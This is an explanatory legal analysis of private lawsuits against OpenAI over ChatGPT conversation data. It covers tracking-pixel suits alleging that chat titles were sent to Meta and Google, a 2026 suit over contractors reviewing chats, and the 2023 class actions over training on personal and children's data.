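Private plaintiffs began suing OpenAI over ChatGPT data more than three years before the Hawaii family did. In June 2023, sixteen people accused the company of training its models on personal data, including children's. In May 2026, two Californians alleged that tracking code on the ChatGPT website told Meta and Google what users were asking about. In September 2026, two more users objected to outside reviewers reading their chats. None of these cases seems to have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI's handling of conversations was lawful.

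### How a tracking pixel works

Saje Lim sued OpenAI Global, LLC in the federal court for Northern California on May 5, 2026. Amargo Couture of San Diego sued the same company in the federal court for Southern California on May 13. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) describes Lim's case as one of the first federal suits over the disclosure of what people tell AI chatbots.

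Both plaintiffs object to two common tools, the Facebook Pixel and Google Analytics. Website owners use them to measure traffic and to find out which visitors respond to their advertising. Early tracking pixels were tiny invisible images, but the Facebook Pixel is a short program. Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for Couture, describes roughly these steps:

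1. OpenAI includes Meta's code in the ChatGPT web page.
2. When a user does something on the page, her browser runs Meta's code along with OpenAI's.
3. Meta's code makes the browser send Meta a separate message about the page and what she did there.
4. The browser attaches any Facebook cookies it holds. Cookies are small pieces of data that identify a browser or an account.
5. If she is logged in to Facebook, one cookie contains her Facebook ID, so Meta can connect the activity to her profile.

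The user sees none of this. Meta can then use the information to choose which advertisements to show her, including advertisements from other companies.

### What the code allegedly sent

Reports disagree about what reached Meta and Google. Bloomberg Law refers to users' queries, while Futurism lists query topics, user IDs and email addresses. Couture's lawyers sometimes write that OpenAI disclosed users' queries, but their detailed allegations and their only example concern the topic of a chat.

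ChatGPT gives each conversation a short title, which appears in the browser tab. PPC Land (2026) describes an example from network traffic that the lawyers reproduce. When a user asked who won the Super Bowl in 2005, the browser sent Meta the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" together with Facebook cookies. Google received the same title.

| Information | Allegedly sent to Meta? | Allegedly sent to Google? |
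|---|---|---|
| Full text of the question | Only in general statements; the example doesn't show it | Only in general statements; the example doesn't show it |
| Title of the chat | Yes | Yes |
| Account identifier | Yes, a Facebook ID | Yes, a Google profile ID |
| Email address | No | Yes, in hashed form, when the user signs up or logs in |

Hashing turns an email address into a fixed string of characters. Couture's lawyers say that Google can "decrypt" the result, which is inaccurate because hashing has no key that reverses it. The privacy concern is still reasonable, because Google can hash the addresses it already knows in the same way and look for a match.

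A title can reveal a lot without repeating anything the user typed. If a girl asked what she should weigh, a title such as "Healthy Weight at Age 12" would disclose her age and her worry. Zweifel-Keegan, whom PPC Land quotes, thought a language model probably writes the title from the user's opening message, but he didn't know whether OpenAI instructs that model to leave out health information. Anyone can get some idea by asking ChatGPT a health question and reading the title, so the lawyers' choice of a football question as their example is a little surprising.

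The recorded traffic is good evidence of how the website behaved in one browser on April 28, 2026, but weaker evidence about Couture, who says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances throughout 2025 and 2026. The timestamps are in Eastern time. Couture lives in California and her lawyers have offices in New York, which suggests that someone else ran the test. She would probably need records from OpenAI, Meta or Google to show what happened to her own questions.

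None of Couture's claims depends on a user's age. Her proposed class covers everyone whose identifying information and ChatGPT communications the website disclosed to outside companies, so it could include minors. The two Hawaii children might belong to it if they used the website, but not if they used only the phone app, which the allegations don't cover.

On a shared computer, the Facebook cookie identifies whoever is logged in to Facebook, who may not be the person typing. If a 12-year-old used her mother's browser to ask ChatGPT about her own weight, Meta might attach the question to her mother's profile.

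### Why Couture calls it a wiretap

Couture relies mainly on the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act and the California Invasion of Privacy Act. Legislators wrote the California law with telephone taps in mind, but judges have applied it to the internet. She also claims invasion of privacy under California's constitution and common law.

The federal law protects the "contents" of a communication, defined to include information about its "substance, purport, or meaning." A chat title could meet that definition even if Meta never received the question. The identifiers alone would not be enough, since the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014) that a Facebook ID and the address of a web page were not contents. Couture's wiretap claims therefore depend heavily on the titles.

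The titles also create a problem for Couture. Wiretap laws generally cover messages that an outsider obtains during transmission. ChatGPT writes the title after the user's question arrives, and the browser then sends the title to Meta. OpenAI could argue that Meta received a new message about the conversation and intercepted nothing. Couture's lawyers say that the browser duplicates the user's communication and transmits it simultaneously, but their example looks more like a summary than a copy.

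Consent is another difficulty under the federal law, which usually requires only one party to a communication to consent. OpenAI was a party to the chat and chose to install the code. Couture relies on an exception for interceptions whose purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong, and argues that linking her data to existing advertising profiles was such a wrong. One federal judge in California accepted similar reasoning in *Brown v. Google* (2021). Other judges have held that a company trying to make money from advertising lacks that purpose.

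California's law is more favorable to Couture because it requires the consent of everyone in the conversation. It also covers a company that helps someone else listen in, which matters because OpenAI can't eavesdrop on its own chat with a user. But OpenAI could answer that Meta and Google were only its tools. Some judges have accepted that defense when a vendor simply records data for a website. Others ask whether the vendor could use the data for its own purposes, and Couture alleges that Meta and Google did.

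Plaintiffs have had some success with similar claims. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit allowed wiretap claims to proceed against Facebook, whose code had made logged-out users' browsers send it copies of their requests to other sites. In August 2025, a jury found that Meta had violated the California law by collecting health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app. That verdict was against the company that received the data, while Couture is suing only the company that allegedly disclosed users' data.

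One of Couture's California claims also requires that the communication be confidential. PPC Land contrasts this with the Justice Department's argument, in February 2026, that conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude are not legally privileged because users share them with a company that collects data. The comparison is limited because privilege determines whether a court can see a conversation, and a person can reasonably expect that Facebook won't see something a judge might. Altman's remark about young people using ChatGPT as a therapist would help Couture, since it shows that OpenAI knew how private the conversations could be.

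### Five thousand dollars per violation

Couture wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the disclosures and pay damages. Under the California law, a plaintiff can recover $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater. She doesn't have to prove that she lost anything. Couture also seeks $10,000, or $100 per day, for each violation of the federal law.

In a hypothetical class action where a million Californians each proved one violation, damages would total $5 billion. If each had 100 chats and a court counted every chat as a separate violation, the total would be $500 billion. A judge would be very unlikely to approve the second figure, because the Ninth Circuit has held that the Constitution can limit wildly disproportionate statutory damages. Even so, the possibility of such an award gives OpenAI a strong reason to settle if a judge approves the class.

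Fixed damages also make it unnecessary to calculate how much of OpenAI's value came from children's data, which is the hardest calculation in the Hawaii case. If that share were 0.1%, the child in the earlier example would receive $100. One proven violation of California's wiretap law would bring $5,000, however short the message. But the Hawaii family couldn't simply claim these damages, because the children sent their messages to OpenAI itself.

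Minors usually have longer than adults to sue under the California law. An adult generally has a year, but California usually doesn't count the time before a person turns 18.

### Whether a line on the home page binds users

ChatGPT's terms contain an arbitration clause and a waiver of class actions. If they bind Couture, she may have to bring her claims alone and in private. Class Action's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a law firm's blog post about the May 5 suit, explains that California courts look for two things: notice of the terms and some act that shows agreement. The post sorts online agreements into four types:

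- Browsewrap: the site treats continued browsing as agreement.
- Sign-in-wrap: the sign-up screen says that using the service means accepting the terms, and links to them.
- Clickwrap: the user clicks a button such as "I agree", with the terms available through a link.
- Scrollwrap: the user must scroll through the terms before clicking.

Courts are least likely to enforce the first type and most likely to enforce the last. ChatGPT's home page falls near the second. A line at the bottom reads, "By messaging ChatGPT, an AI chatbot, you agree to our Terms". The post argues that this notice is no better than a browsewrap agreement, because someone could type and send a question without reading it.

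That seems too strong. The line ties agreement to a specific act, sending a message, while a typical browsewrap agreement sits behind a link that visitors have no reason to open. A judge would probably consider the line's size, color and position. OpenAI also has a better argument against people with accounts, since they had to go through a sign-up screen.

The Hawaii family objects to the terms for a different reason, arguing that a child's click on the "Continue" button has no legal effect. They don't claim that the button was hard to notice. A teenager who used ChatGPT without an account could make both arguments. She would be outside the Hawaii class, which includes only people who clicked "Continue", but might be in Couture's.

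### The tracker suits after filing

Lim's case seems to have lasted about a week. *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, a post by p4sc4l, reports that Lim dropped it on May 13 without prejudice, so Lim could file it again. ChatGPT wrote the post's text, so the court docket would be a safer source. Top Class Actions (2026) still described the suit as new on May 14.

If the date is right, Lim withdrew on the day Couture sued. The two complaints may come from the same investigation. Both estimate that the class contains "millions of individuals", and the recorded traffic in Couture's complaint dates from a week before Lim filed. The lawyers might have wanted a different court or plaintiff, but both explanations are guesses.

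Couture's case has no reported ruling. PPC Land found no public response from OpenAI the day after she sued. If the case continues, OpenAI may have to explain whether its promise not to share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers covers a chat's title.

An earlier suit, filed on March 31, 2026, made nearly identical claims against the AI search company Perplexity and also named Meta and Google as defendants. Futurism reports that the plaintiff voluntarily dismissed it. Neither that case nor Lim's gives Couture a decision to rely on.

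### The suit over "strangers" reading chats

On September 16, 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about how private their conversations are. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Law360's summary gives neither the purpose of the review nor the remedy the two users want. The timing suggests that the suit concerns Project Lily, the contractor program that the press had begun to cover that week. Tech Times UK describes the program's purpose as model evaluation, in which people score ChatGPT's answers. Scoring an answer doesn't change a model, but OpenAI could train on the scores, so this work is closer to training than to safety. OpenAI also says that reviewers may read chats to investigate abuse.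 It is unclear how many of the alleged millions of chats were reviewed for each purpose.

The purpose of a review matters for consent because turning off "Improve the model for everyone" stops reviews for model performance but not for abuse or security. A user who opted out and then found her chat in an evaluation project would have a much stronger case than one who left the setting on.

OpenAI doesn't seem to dispute that contractors read chats. The two users will find it harder to show that the company misled them, because it discloses on its help pages that service providers may read chats. "Poorly advertised" would be a fairer description of the review than "secret", as Tech Times UK calls it. The plaintiffs could argue that few people read help pages, and that a chat window feels like a private conversation, which gives users the impression that no one else is reading.

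Wiretap law fits contractors' review of stored chats less well than it fits tracking code. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal wiretap law, a message can be intercepted only while it is being transmitted. A contractor who opens a stored chat a week later hasn't intercepted it under that rule. A deception claim avoids this problem because it depends on what OpenAI led users to believe.

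European law puts more weight on telling people in advance. Constantin notes that the European Union's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects users' data must be the one to inform them. The ruling doesn't bind American judges, but it means that in Europe OpenAI couldn't rely on the contractors' employers to explain the review.

None of the reported allegations concerns age, but it could change how a court assesses deception. California courts usually ask whether a practice would mislead a reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of a particular group if the company aims its product at that group. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens a month before the suit, so a teenager could argue that the court should consider what an ordinary 14-year-old would understand. A 14-year-old would be much less likely than an adult to expect that a contractor might read her question about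 an eating disorder.

### The class actions of 2023

The claim that OpenAI trained its models on children's data without permission dates from at least June 28, 2023. That day, seven months after ChatGPT's release, sixteen people identified only by their initials sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in *P.M. v. OpenAI*. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that the companies had built their AI products with stolen personal data about hundreds of millions of people, "including children of all ages", who had never knowingly agreed to it.

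The plaintiffs described two sources of training data. One was the public internet, from which OpenAI had allegedly copied 300 billion words. *Creator of buzzy ChatGPT is sued for vacuuming up ‘vast amounts’* (Xie and Poritz, 2023) also reports that figure. The other source was people who used ChatGPT or products that contained it. The plaintiffs said OpenAI took far more from these users than they had reasonably agreed to, and that its disclosures were not conspicuous. OpenAI had added a way to turn off training on new chats only two months earlier.

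In a separate part of the complaint about children, they accused the companies of tracking children deceptively, exploiting them without parental consent and depriving them of the economic value of their data. They also said OpenAI had designed ChatGPT in a way that was inappropriate for children. The Hawaii family's case, with its focus on parental consent and its demand for a share of OpenAI's value, is in some ways a narrower version of these allegations.

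But the two cases involve partly different children. Legal Dive reports that the plaintiffs in *P.M.* wanted to represent millions of people who had never used ChatGPT. Suppose a father wrote about his daughter's surgery on a public blog and OpenAI trained on the post. She never accepted any terms, so the Hawaii family's argument about void contracts would not help her. She would have to show that OpenAI wasn't allowed to use information her father had made public. Yannella and Dickens (2023), in *OpenAI Class Action Likely to Increase Scrutiny of Webscraping and Data Collection*, described the theories about public information as novel.

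The plaintiffs sought damages and an injunction under 15 legal claims, including wiretapping, computer fraud, larceny and unjust enrichment. None was called a children's privacy claim, but age could still have mattered in at least one, because California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other laws, potentially including those that protect children. As in Florida's later complaint, most allegations were "upon information and belief", so they established little about which data OpenAI had used.

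On September 5, 2023, another law firm, Morgan & Morgan, filed a very similar suit, *A.T. v. OpenAI*. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2023) opens with the same quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking and repeats the allegation about "children of all ages", but has no separate section about children, so a minor's age added little to the case.

| | *P.M. v. OpenAI* | *A.T. v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
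| Filed | June 28, 2023 | September 5, 2023 |
| Named plaintiffs | 16 | 2 |
| Length of the complaint | 157 pages | 121 pages |
| Legal claims | 15 | 11 |
| Separate part about children | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Plaintiffs withdrew it on September 15, 2023 | Judge dismissed it in May 2024, with permission to revise |

The plaintiffs in *P.M.* dropped their case after 11 weeks, before any judge had considered the merits of the allegations about children. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed *A.T.*, which became known as *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in May 2024 at the request of OpenAI and Microsoft. He objected that the complaint's length and its many arguments about the dangers of AI made the legal claims hard to assess. He did not decide whether OpenAI may train on users' conversations.

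### Conversation data in later cases

The Hawaii suit appears to be the main private case since September 2026 that directly concerns ChatGPT conversation data. James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and representatives of Mathias Habib filed four other private suits in San Francisco the same week, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Those suits allege that OpenAI's products harmed people. Chats may be important evidence in them, but the use of chats as data is not the main complaint.

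The Hawaii family's lawyers have avoided the breadth that hurt *A.T.* They mainly ask whether a child can accept ChatGPT's terms, and a judge can decide that without forming a view on scraping or the future of AI.

A copyright case may help the family more than the earlier privacy suits. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, and PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a federal judge refused to pause an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. The family could cite that order if OpenAI argued that searching its chats was too burdensome or intrusive. But they would need different records, showing which conversations OpenAI put into its training sets, and it would be hard to find two particular children in anonymized chats.
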